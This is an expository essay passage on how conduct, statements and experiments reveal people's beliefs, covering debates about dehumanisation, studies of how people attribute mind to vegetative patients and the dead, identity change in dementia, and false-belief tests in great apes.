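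The son is usually much less likely to hold a particular theory of personhood than to believe that his mother is a person, because he could have the belief without the theory. If the observer gives the belief a probability of 0.5, they might divide it into 0.15 for the biological theory, 0.15 for the soul-based theory, 0.05 for the relational theory and 0.15 for no theory at all. If all four kinds of son are equally likely to visit, the visits can't change the relative probabilities of these four options. Even if the observer became certain that the son believes his mother is a person, the probability that he holds the biological theory would only rise to 0.3.

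People often judge a detailed description more likely than a simpler one it contains. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about an outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda, and most thought it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. The more detailed description made a better story. "He cares for her because he holds that every living human organism is a person" is also a better story than "he thinks she's a person", but it is less likely to be true because it claims more. This follows from arithmetic alone, whereas researchers on animal minds disagree about whether to prefer simple explanations.

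A detailed theory can become more probable than a vague belief if we observe something that the theory makes more likely than the vague belief does. The son's reaction to the remark about frozen embryos would be evidence of this kind, but more hair-brushing would not.

### What the visits rule out

Conduct can rule out a hypothesis that makes it almost impossible. The son hasn't forgotten his mother, and he doesn't think she died and was buried three years ago, or that she lives in another town. He also doesn't think entering her room would kill him, unless he is extremely brave or wants to die.

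Behaviour tests beliefs and motives together, so it usually rules out a combination of them. He can't be certain that she has gone, think he owes her nothing, dislike visiting, get nothing out of it, feel no pressure from anyone, and still visit every week for years. Since he does visit, at least one of the other claims must be false, but we can't tell which from the visits.

### When observers disagree about which way conduct points

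When observers disagree about how likely some conduct is under each rival belief, the same evidence can move their conclusions further apart. Suppose two historians start with even odds on whether a group of guards saw their prisoners as less than human. The first thinks public humiliation is twice as likely if they did, and the second thinks it is ten times as likely if they didn't. After two independent cases of humiliation, the first historian's odds are 4 to 1 in favour, and the second's are 100 to 1 against.

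Philosophers and psychologists disagree in a similar way about dehumanisation. On the familiar view, people can commit atrocities partly because they think of their victims as animals or things. Critics argue that the atrocities themselves often show that the perpetrators think of their victims as human.

In *Real Dehumanization*, David Livingstone Smith (2025) quotes a well-known version of this criticism from the philosopher Stanley Cavell. Some slave-owners said their slaves were not human, but Cavell doubts they meant it. A slave-owner wants a hand to serve him at table, not a paw. He doesn't go to great lengths to convert his horses to Christianity, or to keep them from hearing about it. He humiliates his slaves, punishes them and feels jealous of them. In Cavell's view, everything in the relationship shows that he treats them as "more or less human".

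The argument is at least three centuries older than Cavell. In 1680 Morgan Godwyn asked why slave-owners made some slaves overseers of others if they were mere brutes, since nobody appoints cattle as lieutenants. But Smith points out that Godwyn also reported hearing from English defenders of slavery that Africans resembled men but were not men. So Godwyn's book contains evidence from the slave-owners' conduct that they thought slaves were human, and evidence from their statements that they did not.

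Kate Manne (2016), in *Humanism*, applies the criticism to mass violence. By "humanism" she means the view that cruelty often comes from failing to recognise other people as fellow human beings. She accepts that this explanation is sometimes right but thinks philosophers greatly overstate how much it explains. Even people who take part in atrocities under the influence of dehumanising propaganda often act as though their victims seem "human, all too human". Her example is the mass rape of women during genocides.

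Humiliation seems to be evidence against the view that perpetrators see their victims as less than human. *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019), a psychologist's critique that drew several published replies in 2021, takes up Manne's point that people kill rats but don't make them watch other rats die, or kill one publicly to warn the rest. Humiliation makes sense only if the victim has some dignity to lose and can understand the loss.

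### Smith's reply

Smith agrees that perpetrators see their victims as human, but he thinks they see them as subhuman at the same time, even though the two views contradict each other. We can't help seeing a human being when one stands in front of us, but we also defer to people we take to be experts. When a physicist says that a chair is mostly empty space, we believe it even though the chair looks solid. If people with authority say that some group only looks human, we may come to believe that too, while still seeing its members as human. Smith thinks this contradiction produces the kind of horror we feel at a werewolf but not at an ordinary wolf.

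Smith gives the example of Maria, who took part in a 1993 pogrom in the Romanian village of Hadareni, where a mob killed three Roma men. She told a journalist that Roma were not really people, but also that they were criminals, which only people can be. An interpreter who follows Davidson and looks for a consistent set of beliefs will probably decide that "not really people" was an insult. Smith prefers what he calls a Freudian approach, which allows that Maria sincerely believed both things.

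He also thinks Cavell looks for humanity in the wrong place. Nazis never denied that Jews looked human, and forced them to wear a yellow star partly because they couldn't otherwise tell who was Jewish. If people think a hidden essence makes someone human, much as children think the raccoon disguised as a skunk is still a raccoon, a slave-owner can insist on a hand and still believe the slave isn't really human.

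Some illustrative figures show how far this reply works. Suppose the probability that a perpetrator humiliates his victim is 0.05 if he thinks the victim is simply an animal, 0.5 if he thinks the victim is fully human and hates him, and 0.5 if he holds the contradictory view Smith attributes to him. Humiliation then favours each of the last two explanations by ten to one over the first, which is the one Cavell and Manne attack. It doesn't change the odds between the other two. Smith therefore has a good answer to Cavell, but the mixed conduct Cavell describes can't support Smith's account over simple hatred, because it is equally likely under both.

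Smith also claims that the contradiction inspires the worst cruelty, which could restore some support for his account. If that is right, extreme cruelty should be more likely on his account. To check this, we would need to know how cruel people are when they hate someone without dehumanising them, and his historical examples don't include that comparison.

Smith's account attributes two beliefs where Manne needs one, but that isn't enough reason to reject it. "He thinks they are human and subhuman" is less probable than "he thinks they are human", but Smith accepts both claims, so they aren't rivals. The rival to Smith's account is "he thinks they are human and doesn't think they are subhuman", which also combines two claims.

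Smith relies mostly on what perpetrators have said. Wilhelm Bayer, who ran a children's hospital in Hamburg, faced charges after the war for his part in the murder of 56 disabled children. He objected that a crime against humanity needs human victims, and that the children were not human beings. Smith thinks it implausible that Bayer was lying. However, a doctor who didn't believe this would have had an excellent reason to say it in court, so the statement alone is weak evidence. Werner Catel is a better example, because what he said is hard to explain as a courtroom tactic. He had taken part in the same killing programme, and he was still calling such children "monsters" in a 1962 book and defending their killing in a magazine interview two years later.

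### Cruelty to humans and kindness to animals

Several of Over's challenges imply that the usual evidence for dehumanisation is almost as likely without it. Propagandists compared Tutsis in Rwanda to snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. Nazi propaganda called Jews parasites and worms, but often called them swindlers and traitors in the same pamphlet. Over's alternative explanation is that "louse" is an efficient insult because it suggests at once that a group is threatening, contaminating and low in status. A propagandist could want to convey that about people he knew were human.

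She also doubts that seeing someone as less than human leads to harm. People adore their pets and pay to protect pandas, and Hitler loved his dogs. This bears on the son too. People can be devoted to creatures they don't regard as persons, so devoted care is poor evidence that the carer thinks he is looking after a person.

Researchers who study dehumanisation objected to Over's account of their view. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called it a straw man. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, welcomed her questions but also thought she was mainly attacking an exaggerated version. The complaint has some force, since one can believe that dehumanisation raises the risk of harm without believing that it always leads to harm. But her point about evidence still holds, because a researcher who collects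 only the animal comparisons hasn't established how often people make them without dehumanising anyone.

### Five experiments on harming strangers

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested whether the link between dehumanization and violence depends on why people do harm. In instrumental violence, the perpetrator harms someone to get something else, such as money. In moral violence, he thinks the victim deserves it. They predicted that seeing less of a mind in the victim would make only instrumental violence easier, because someone who wants to punish needs a victim who can deserve the punishment, suffer from it and understand it.

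The researchers defined dehumanisation narrowly, as crediting someone with less ability to plan, to feel things such as pain, and to have emotions such as love and hatred. In the first two experiments, participants said how far they approved of a violent practice and then rated the victims' minds. In the third, the researchers varied the description of a stranger and asked whether participants would break his thumb. In the last two, some participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin before rating his mind, while others only rated it.

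| Experiment | Harm for some other goal | Harm that the victim seems to deserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval of violent practices (187 people) | Sweatshops and animal experiments: the less mind people saw, the more they approved (correlation −0.39) | Executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers: no link (−0.01) |
| 2. Approval of drone strikes (101 people) | Strikes that kill Iraqi civilians: −0.34 | Strikes that kill terrorists: no significant link (0.11) |
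| 3. Willingness to break a thumb, from 1 to 7 (363 people) | For $2 million: 4.64 for "a man", 3.90 for a man with a name and personality | For recruiting women into prostitution: 4.04 and 4.13 |
| 4. Rating of a stranger's mind, from 1 to 5 (352 people) | For $10: 3.91 after imagining the harm, 4.46 without | For being evil: 3.98 after imagining it, 3.78 without |
| 5. The same, with the stranger asleep (362 people) | 2.99 after imagining the harm, 2.85 without | 3.60 after imagining it, 2.98 without |

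The pattern is close to the prediction, which suggests that what harm shows about a person's beliefs depends on his motive. If someone harmed a stranger for profit, we have some reason to suspect that he thought the stranger had less of a mind, but we have no such reason if he did it as a punishment.

In the last experiment, a sleeping stranger's mind got low ratings, but people who imagined punishing him rated it much higher than people who didn't, even though he was asleep in both cases. Imagining the punishment apparently changed how they saw him, much as S.R.'s care may have sustained her belief that her husband could hear her.

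The experiments have several weaknesses. The participants were Americans on an online work site who were paid 25 cents to imagine harm, and none of them humiliated anyone. The first experiment grouped sweatshop workers with laboratory animals. In the third, the description of the stranger affected people's willingness to harm him for money but not to punish him, but the difference between those two effects missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.086). Over also overstates the results when she cites them as showing that reflecting on a target's mental states increases morally motivated violence. The richer description of the stranger didn't make people more willing to punish him.

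The experiments also do little to challenge Smith's account. Nazis thought that Jews were conspiring to rule the world, which requires a great deal of planning. Rai and colleagues' definition treats that belief as attributing a mind to Jews, and therefore as humanising them. The belief is still compatible with dehumanisation in Smith's sense, because he defines "less than human" as having essentially less intrinsic value than human beings have, and a creature can have less value and be very clever. *Reply to Fincher et al* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2018) later defended the team's narrow definition as a strength of the research. That definition makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means that they can't settle whether Maria thought her victims were subhuman.

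### Whether people mean it literally

More recently, researchers have asked people directly. In a standard measure, participants look at the "Ascent of Man" picture, in which a four-legged ancestor turns by stages into an upright human, and place a group along it. Critics suspected that people who put a group near the four-legged end were only expressing dislike. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, tried to separate dehumanisation from dislike. They pooled earlier research on 128,022 people, surveyed another 3,773 across four violent conflicts, including the Russian-Ukrainian and Israeli-Palestinian conflicts, and ran an experiment with 753 Americans. They concluded that the two are distinct, that people often mean dehumanisation literally, and that it can increase support for violence.

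This makes it hard to argue that such talk is always a metaphor for dislike. It is weaker evidence about perpetrators, because supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it, and because someone who says a group is literally less evolved may still rely on its members' humanity when trying to shame them.

Manne (2026) argues that we can often explain misogynistic cruelty without dehumanisation. She thinks it often comes from a sense that certain women have done wrong, that certain privileged men are entitled to violate them, or that women don't matter, at least when they threaten such men. The last of these is quite close to what Smith means by "less than human". The difference is that a man could think a woman stops mattering when she threatens him, whereas Smith's dehumaniser thinks she always had less value because of what she is. If the man then humiliates her, his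 conduct is consistent with either belief.

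## What people's answers add, and how questions mislead

When someone's conduct fits two beliefs equally well, we can ask them which one they hold. A nurse might learn more about the son from a minute's conversation than from three years of watching him. If he tells her that his mother can't hear him but he promised his father to look after her, the nurse can set aside several rival explanations. We know what Tim and S.R. believed only because interviewers talked to them.

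An honest answer can still mislead if the respondent understood the question differently from the person who asked it. Such a misunderstanding is unlikely with "Can she hear you?" but quite likely with "Is she still the same person?" or "Is she already dead?" Other answers are clear but don't show which theory the respondent holds. A plain yes to "Is she still a person?" fits the biological, relational and soul-based theories equally well.

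### Less mind than a dead man

Gray, Knickman and Wegner (2011), in *More dead than dead*, asked 201 people about a fictional man called David. A truck hits David's car on his way home from dinner, and he recovers, dies or enters a persistent vegetative state, depending on the version of the story. Each participant read one version and rated six statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), including that David has a personality, knows right from wrong and can remember the events of his life.

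The average rating was 1.77 for the man who recovered, −0.29 for the man who died and −1.73 for the vegetative patient. Participants apparently thought the patient had less of a mind than the dead man, which is strange, because we would expect a dead man to have no mind at all.

Gray's team explained the result by implicit dualism, meaning that people think of the mind as separate from the body and able to outlast it, even if they wouldn't say so. On this explanation, when people read that David has died, they imagine his mind continuing somewhere, but when they read about the patient, they think of his body. This would be a tacit theory close to the soul-based one, and Gray's team inferred it from a few ratings.

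A second experiment added a version in which David is a corpse in a coffin underground. Non-religious participants did not rate the patient below the corpse. This fits the explanation, since the coffin would make them think of the dead man as a body too. In a third experiment, participants imagined having the accident themselves. They again rated the vegetative state as involving less mind than death, and they rated it as worse for them.

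Gray's team noted the irony that religious participants ascribed less mind to the patient, although religious people are more likely to favour life support. On these results, an observer who heard a religious woman argue for keeping David alive would often be wrong to infer that she thinks he still has a mind. Her views need not conflict, because she may think that nobody has the right to end a human life, or that David is a person simply because he is a living human being.

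### Which David the question was about

Gomes and Parrott (2014), in *Epicurean Aspects of Mental State Attributions*, objected to how Gray's team wrote the story. Participants who read about the vegetative patient learned that the accident had destroyed his entire brain, except for the part that kept him breathing, and that his body was only "technically" alive. Anyone who thinks people need brains to remember things would infer that he remembers nothing. The ratings may therefore show what people think about a man with almost no brain rather than about vegetative patients in general.

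Gomes and Parrott had another explanation for why the dead man's rating was close to the middle of the scale. They named it after Epicurus, who held that we no longer exist once we are dead. Suppose a participant agrees with Epicurus and has to rate "David knows right from wrong". If she disagrees with the statement, she seems to imply that David still exists and lacks this knowledge. A man who has never hit his wife faces the same problem when asked whether he has stopped beating her, because yes and no both concede something false. So the participant chooses 0, "neither agree nor disagree". She can give the patient −3 because he clearly exists.

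On this explanation, people rate the dead man higher because they think he is gone, which is nearly the opposite of thinking his mind lives on. The explanation can also account for the corpse experiment, because a story that places David in a coffin implies that he still exists, so participants are free to disagree.

As a test, Gomes and Parrott proposed asking whether the dead David is left- or right-handed. A mind without a body has no hands, so implicit dualists should disagree that he is either. People who think he no longer exists should choose the midpoint again.

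The original ratings already gave some reason to doubt the Epicurean explanation. Ratings for the dead man averaged near 0, but their standard deviation was 1.76, the widest spread of the three groups. Many participants must therefore have agreed or disagreed quite firmly, and their opposing answers cancelled out in the average.

Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd (2016), in *More Dead than Dead?*, then ran two experiments. In the first, 186 people each read one of the three original stories or a new one, which said that David had entered a vegetative state and would never wake up, but did not mention a destroyed brain. The second experiment used the same four stories with another 193 people and changed only the statements, which now began with "After his recovery", "After his accident" or "After his death".

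| What happened to David | Gray's team | New experiment 1 | New experiment 2, with the time stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| He recovered | 1.77 | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| He died | −0.29 | 0.43 | −1.70 |
| Vegetative, brain destroyed | −1.73 | −1.50 | −2.12 |
| Vegetative, brain not mentioned | – | −0.23 | −1.68 |

Leaving out any mention of the destroyed brain removed about two-thirds of the gap between the patient and the dead man. The remaining gap was inconsistent, with participants rating the dead man more likely to remember his life but the patient more likely to influence events. When the statements specified a time, the gap disappeared, and both men got clearly negative ratings.

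Gomes and colleagues explain the change by how people read stories. If someone asks whether Anna Karenina loves her son, we think about how she treats him in the novel. It would be odd to answer no on the grounds that she is dead by the end. Similarly, a participant who read "David has a personality" may have thought of the young man who went to college in Michigan and came home to work in the family business. Stating the time lowered the dead man's rating by more than two points and barely changed the rating of the man who recovered. We would expect this if many participants had been thinking of David before the crash.

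This also removes the need for the Epicurean explanation, and Gomes and colleagues dropped it. The new ratings also count against it. "After his death, David knows right from wrong" still seems to presuppose that David exists, so people who avoid that presupposition should have kept choosing 0, but most of them disagreed with the statement.

A defender of implicit dualism could reply that the words "After his death" led people to replace an intuition with a considered opinion. The experiments don't rule this out. But the conclusion Gray's team drew depends on the original ratings being about David after his death, and the large effect of adding three words suggests that many weren't.

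Some participants do seem to be dualists, and are open about it. In the second new experiment, people who agreed more strongly that the soul lives on after death attributed more of a mind to the dead man (a correlation of 0.68). The most religious third still rated him significantly above the patient with the destroyed brain, though not significantly above the other patient. Part of the irony about religious participants may therefore come from their high rating of the dead man's mind rather than a low rating of the patient's.

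The son could misunderstand a question in the same way. If a researcher asks whether his mother has a sense of humour, he may say "Oh yes, a wicked one," and mean the woman who used to tell jokes at Christmas. The researcher would be wrong to record that he thinks she is finding things funny now.

### Not the same person

Participants in these experiments had never met David, but Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, used online support groups to survey 248 people whose relatives or friends had real, progressive brain diseases. Most were women, three-quarters described a spouse or partner, and 79 per cent had daily contact with the patient.

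The patients had one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease (114 patients) is best known for destroying memory. Frontotemporal dementia (76 patients) often changes people's moral behaviour, making them dishonest, callous or indifferent to social rules. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS (58 patients), mainly takes away control of the muscles, and served as a comparison. Participants rated the patient's symptoms and how far the patient had changed on a long list of traits. They also answered four questions about identity, with these average results:

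| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

Frontotemporal dementia did the most damage to perceived identity and ALS the least, although all three diseases interfered with daily life to about the same extent. Strohminger and Nichols found that change in moral traits such as honesty, loyalty and compassion was by far the strongest predictor of perceived identity change. When change in moral traits was one standard deviation greater, perceived identity change was 0.73 standard deviations greater, with the other factors held constant. Difficulty with language had a small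 effect (0.15). Memory loss, depression and change in traits with little moral content, such as curiosity and humour, had no measurable effect.

The finding about memory is less certain among the Alzheimer's patients, where it matters most. In that group the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, compared with 0.52 for moral change. The memory estimate wasn't statistically significant, but with only 114 patients the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

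Cause and effect are also uncertain, because the same person rated the patient's morals, the patient's identity and their relationship in a single survey. A wife whose husband has become cruel may say he seems like a stranger because the marriage has broken down. Strohminger and Nichols tested a model with this causal order and found weaker estimates than in their own model, in which loss of identity damages the relationship. That is some evidence for their order, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish it.

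A more basic objection is that "the same person" can mean two things. Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which is being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. Two new copies of a novel are qualitatively identical but numerically two. A man who has gone bald is numerically the same man, though he is qualitatively different. People who hear "She's not the same person since the divorce" understand it to mean that she has changed, not that she is numerically a different woman.

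Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, argue that many experiments on personal identity don't separate identity from similarity, so they don't support the conclusions that psychologists draw about common sense. If that is right about the dementia survey, the relatives were reporting that the patient had changed a great deal and that moral changes seemed the deepest, not that he had been replaced by a different person.

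De Freitas and colleagues (2018) replied that the simplest interpretation of the findings as a whole is that people see moral goodness as the quality that defines a person. "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person," they write. On that interpretation, at least some of the relatives did mean that someone had gone.

The wording of the survey mostly supports Starmans and Bloom. Its questions are about "the patient" throughout, including the depth of the changes the patient has experienced, and only someone who still exists can have experienced them. The answers also come in degrees. A rating of 3 out of 5 can easily mean "he is like his old self in some ways", but it is hard to see how he could be numerically the same man to that degree. De Freitas and colleagues can point to one end of the depth scale, which describes changes that "fundamentally change who the person is". But we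 also use "who she is" for someone's character, as when we say that kindness is just who she is.

Strohminger's summary also fits the weaker reading. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, she said that someone can change quite a bit and "still seem like basically the same person", but that damage to moral faculties can make a person unrecognisable. Being unrecognisable does not imply that the person is gone. Strohminger and Nichols also quote, from earlier research, a woman whose husband had frontotemporal dementia. She said it was "as if" a different person had crawled into his skin.

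Whether a patient is the same person is also a separate question from whether he is a person at all. A man with frontotemporal dementia who insults his guests is clearly still a person. Even if his wife literally believed that a stranger had replaced him, she would think the stranger was a person. So when a son says, "That's not my mum any more," he may mean that she has changed beyond recognition, that his mother has ceased to exist, or that they no longer have the relationship they had. None of these settles whether he thinks she is a person.

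### Whether "already dead" is a metaphor

The same doubt arises about relatives who call a living patient dead. James Bernat, a defender of the biological definition of death, maintains that only organisms can literally die and that any other use of the word is a metaphor. If the relatives were speaking metaphorically, they may all have believed that the patient was alive.

Holland and colleagues compare relatives of vegetative and minimally conscious patients to judge whether relatives of vegetative patients are speaking metaphorically when they say they have lost them. Minimally conscious patients have some awareness, so they count as alive on every standard definition of death, and any relatives who speak of having lost them must be using a metaphor. If relatives of vegetative patients were using a metaphor too, they should sound much the same, but Holland and colleagues argue that they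 don't.

Holland and colleagues' examples of the first group are Trevor and Elspeth, who each had a minimally conscious brother. Trevor agreed that part of him felt he had lost his brother, but said the only way to be positive was to help him get back. Elspeth said her brother, in great pain, had leaned forward and looked at her, which she took to mean that he wanted to die. Both plainly thought of their brothers as alive. The researchers contrast them with relatives such as Brian, who said his brother was dead and not dead, and Harry, who said Zoe was in "no man's land".

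A comparison group is a good idea because it gives some sense of how relatives talk when they are certainly speaking figuratively, but this comparison is not fair. Neither Trevor nor Elspeth calls the patient dead in the extracts, so they don't show how the word sounds as a metaphor. The interviewer also asked the relatives different questions, and some people repeat a phrase that an interviewer offers them. The interviewer asked Trevor whether part of him felt he had "lost" his brother, but asked Tim whether his mother did "in effect die in the accident". The interviewer reminded Harry of an earlier remark that the Zoe he knew had died four years before, and then suggested that she was "between life and death somehow". Harry began his reply with "No" before agreeing.

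Even a real difference between the groups would not show that the relatives of vegetative patients meant "dead" literally. Even as a metaphor, the word fits someone who will never again be aware of anything far better than someone who leans forward and looks at his sister, so we would expect the relatives of vegetative patients to use it more and take it back less readily. The relatives of minimally conscious patients may also be confused. As Edgar and colleagues point out, such a patient can seem neither conscious nor unconscious, and neither an agent nor a passive object.

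Brian's other descriptions of his brother Aaron are certainly figurative. He said that the engine had gone, that somebody had taken the motherboard out, and that the lights were on but there was nobody in. When he called Aaron dead, that could have been another metaphor. Similarly, a living woman could say "the Zoe you knew died" about her own younger self.

A better sign of literal belief is whether the speaker defends the claim when someone objects to it. James Howe was the neurologist of Tony Bland, whom the Hillsborough stadium disaster left in a vegetative state. Bland's case established that British doctors may withdraw treatment from such patients. Howe told the interviewers that Bland had already been dead when treatment ended. When they objected that Bland's heart was beating and that he was breathing unaided, Howe replied that what matters is consciousness, and that the heart is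 "just a pump". Because he defended his claim with a general view about what death is, his answer is much stronger evidence of a literal belief than any of the relatives' remarks, although it comes from a doctor who had spent years thinking about the question.

But the relatives' wishes would make no sense if they thought Zoe and Charlie were already dead in the ordinary way. Harry wanted doctors to give Zoe a drug so she could go to sleep forever, and Tania couldn't face sitting with Charlie for up to three weeks to watch him die.

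Holland and colleagues can accept this, because they don't claim that relatives think the patient is simply dead. In their view, our ordinary concept of death has a biological part and a part about consciousness, and a vegetative patient meets only the second. That could well be true, but a relative would say the same things if they thought the patient was literally alive and "dead" was the best available word for what had happened to the patient's mind.

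### Questions that people reject

Some relatives won't answer questions about personhood at all. In *The End of Personhood*, Blumenthal-Barby (2023) argues that bioethicists should stop asking whether patients are persons and ask directly how we ought to treat them. One of her reasons is that people she and her colleagues asked about personhood found the questions "puzzling and offensive".

Matthews (2024), in *Personhood, Dementia, and Bioethics*, traces this report to a 2021 study by Blumenthal-Barby, Kristin Kostick and others of family members and health professionals caring for minimally conscious patients. A relative who has seen her husband follow her with his eyes might well be baffled to be asked whether he is a person. We can't infer from her reaction how she would respond to the same question about a patient who she accepted would never regain awareness.

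Matthews agrees that doctors and researchers should be careful with the word at the bedside. He follows Karola Kreitmair, who distinguishes avoiding a word where it will hurt people from giving up the concept. Courts and hospitals still have to decide, for example, when someone with Alzheimer's disease needs a guardian. Matthews thinks they rely on a version of the psychological theory, which he traces to Locke and Kant, even when nobody explains the decision to the family in those terms.

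Matthews also doubts that ordinary people find the philosophers' concept as alien as Blumenthal-Barby suggests. Lindemann's family would have pitied anyone who asked whether Carla was a person, but they were talking about someone they loved. People are much readier to deny personhood to strangers. They call dementia a "living death" and say that patients lose their selves, often when a patient still has most of the relevant abilities. Philosophers have spent decades arguing against such claims, so Matthews finds it ironic that Blumenthal-Barby worries about philosophers imposing an offensive idea.

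This is a good reason not to generalise from families to everyone else. But "living death", like "already dead", may be a figure of speech, so it is weak evidence that the public holds the psychological theory. Matthews admits that he knows of no clear research testing whether people think of healthy adults as persons in this sense. He argues instead that we constantly explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires, and in doing so treat one another as rational, and therefore as persons. But we also explain a dog's behaviour by what it wants and where it thinks the ball is, usually without concluding that the dog is a person.

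If the son refused to say whether his mother is a person, he might have no theory of personhood and not know how to answer. He might also have a firm view and think the answer is too obvious to need saying. In everyday English "person" often just means "human being", and a man asked whether his mother is a human being may reasonably find the question strange. Or he might understand the philosophical question and reject its assumption that her status depends on passing some test. He could also be afraid that the doctors will stop treatment if he gives the wrong answer.

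Puzzlement and offence are evidence for different explanations. Someone who is puzzled may have no view or may not know what the word means, but someone who takes offence has usually understood that the question allows that his mother might not be a person. He may object because he holds a rival theory, or because he loves her and thinks the question is rude. When people refuse to tell strangers whether they love their children, we don't infer that they have never thought about it.

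A refusal is some evidence against the view that the son accepts the diagnosis and holds the psychological theory. If he did both, he might find the question painful, but probably not puzzling, because he would already have had to ask it himself.

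## Tests that separate rival beliefs

The son may refuse to say why his mother is a person, or he may make up a reason on the spot. We can still look for a situation in which the rival explanations of his care would lead him to do different things. A separating test is an observation that rival attributions predict differently, so that its likelihood ratio is far from 1. To design one:

1. Write down the rivals, including dull ones such as habit.
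2. Find a situation in which they predict different conduct.
3. Check that the situation leaves his motives alone, so that a change of motive can't explain the result.
4. Write down the predictions, then watch what he does.

Suppose the son talks to his mother every afternoon. He may think she can hear him, or he may think she can't and talk to her because he promised his father to look after her. A hearing test then shows that she is completely deaf. The news doesn't affect his promise, his love for her or the length of his journey. He should stop talking, or switch to something she might feel, such as holding her hand, if he was talking so that she would hear, but he has no reason to change if he was keeping a promise. Moving her to a home two hours away would be a worse test, because he might come less often whichever belief he held.

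The result would be more informative if the son stopped talking than if he continued. If he continues, he may be keeping his promise, but he may also distrust the hearing test or be talking out of habit.

Nobody seems to have run tests like this on relatives. But for nearly fifty years psychologists have similarly asked whether apes and infants, who can't tell us what they think, have beliefs about what others believe or only follow rules about how others behave.

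### Why researchers use false beliefs

In 1978 the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, meaning the ability to attribute mental states to themselves and others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes the response of Dennett and two other philosophers, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman. If an ape and its competitor both know where some food is, the ape can predict where the competitor will go from the food's location alone. The ape needs to think about the competitor's mind only if the competitor is mistaken about where the food is.

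Dennett suggested a test in which a chimpanzee watches an experimenter leave the key to a banana locker in Box A. While the experimenter is away, someone else moves the key to Box B. A chimpanzee that attributes beliefs should expect the experimenter to go to Box A, although it knows the key is in Box B. A chimpanzee that thinks only about the key should expect him to go to Box B.

*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the best-known false-belief test for children, which uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child has to say where Sally will think the marble is. Children usually start to get this right between the ages of four and six. Researchers now give similar stories to language models.

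Apes failed tests of this kind for many years. Then *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016) reported a success using an eye tracker, which records where an animal looks. The apes watched videos in which someone in a gorilla suit hit a man and hid in one of two haystacks. The man went to fetch a stick, and in some versions the attacker switched haystacks and then left while the man was away. When the man came back, the apes tended to look at the haystack where he wrongly thought the attacker was hiding.

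### An ape that reads only behaviour

The apes could have made the same prediction by using a rule about behaviour, such as "people look for things where they last saw them". Despite the word "saw", an ape could apply this rule without thinking about minds, by observing whether there was a clear line from the man's face to Kong.

Daniel Povinelli was at first an enthusiast for chimpanzee theory of mind and became one of its best-known critics. In experiments he published with Timothy Eddy in 1996, chimpanzees didn't beg from people whose backs were turned but did beg from people with buckets over their heads. Brian Hare and colleagues thought begging was an unnatural task for chimpanzees, which usually compete for food. In 2000 they put a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of an enclosure, with some food in the open and some behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant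 animal. The low-ranking chimpanzees preferred the hidden food.

Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence*, argued that results like Hare's can't settle the question. An ape can't observe what another ape sees, so an ape that understands seeing has to infer it from cues, such as which way the other's head is pointing, and then predict what the other will do. An ape with no idea of seeing might predict the same behaviour directly from the cues. The two will behave alike in every experiment in which the cues are present whenever the mental state is. Philosophers call this the logical problem.

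Strevens made much the same objection about children and essences. He argued that a child can predict that a calf will moo without any belief about an essence that makes cows moo.

Experimenters can weaken the case for the rule about behaviour by changing the context while keeping a person's movements the same. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a study in which a man feeding chimpanzees stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. The chimpanzees normally rushed to that bucket ahead of him. They stayed where they were for longer if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction, presumably because they understood that he was going to fetch the device. They weren't responding to his movement alone, but a rule that people go towards sudden noises would also explain the delay, and a critic can always add another rule.

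Cameron Buckner has complained that critics of claims that animals read minds set a standard humans would fail, since people also have to work out one another's thoughts from cues. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that apes have no theory of mind, but it doesn't answer the narrower objection that these experiments would have come out the same whether or not apes have one. With people, we have other evidence of a theory of mind, including what they tell us.

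### A barrier that only some apes could see through

In 1998 Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist who doubted the existing evidence, proposed an experiment to avoid the problem. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles that, from a distance, differed only in the colour of their frames, and find that it could see through only one pair. It would then meet someone wearing one of the pairs. Since it had never watched anyone wearing either pair, it would have no rule about how wearers behave. To know whether the person could see, it would have to draw on its own experience with the goggles.

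In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) combined this idea with a false-belief test. They tested 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans) and used barriers instead of goggles.

1. The apes watched videos in which Kong hid an object in one of two boxes and a man then found it. This taught them that the man would search for the object and that either box could contain it.
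2. An experimenter spent about five minutes showing each ape a white barrier and moving food and other objects behind it. For 23 apes the barrier was opaque. For the other 24 it was made of mesh that they could see through from close up. From further away the barriers looked identical.
3. On a later day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same video. Kong hid the object in one box while the man watched. The man went behind a barrier like the one the ape had met. Kong moved the object to the other box, then took it out and left with it.
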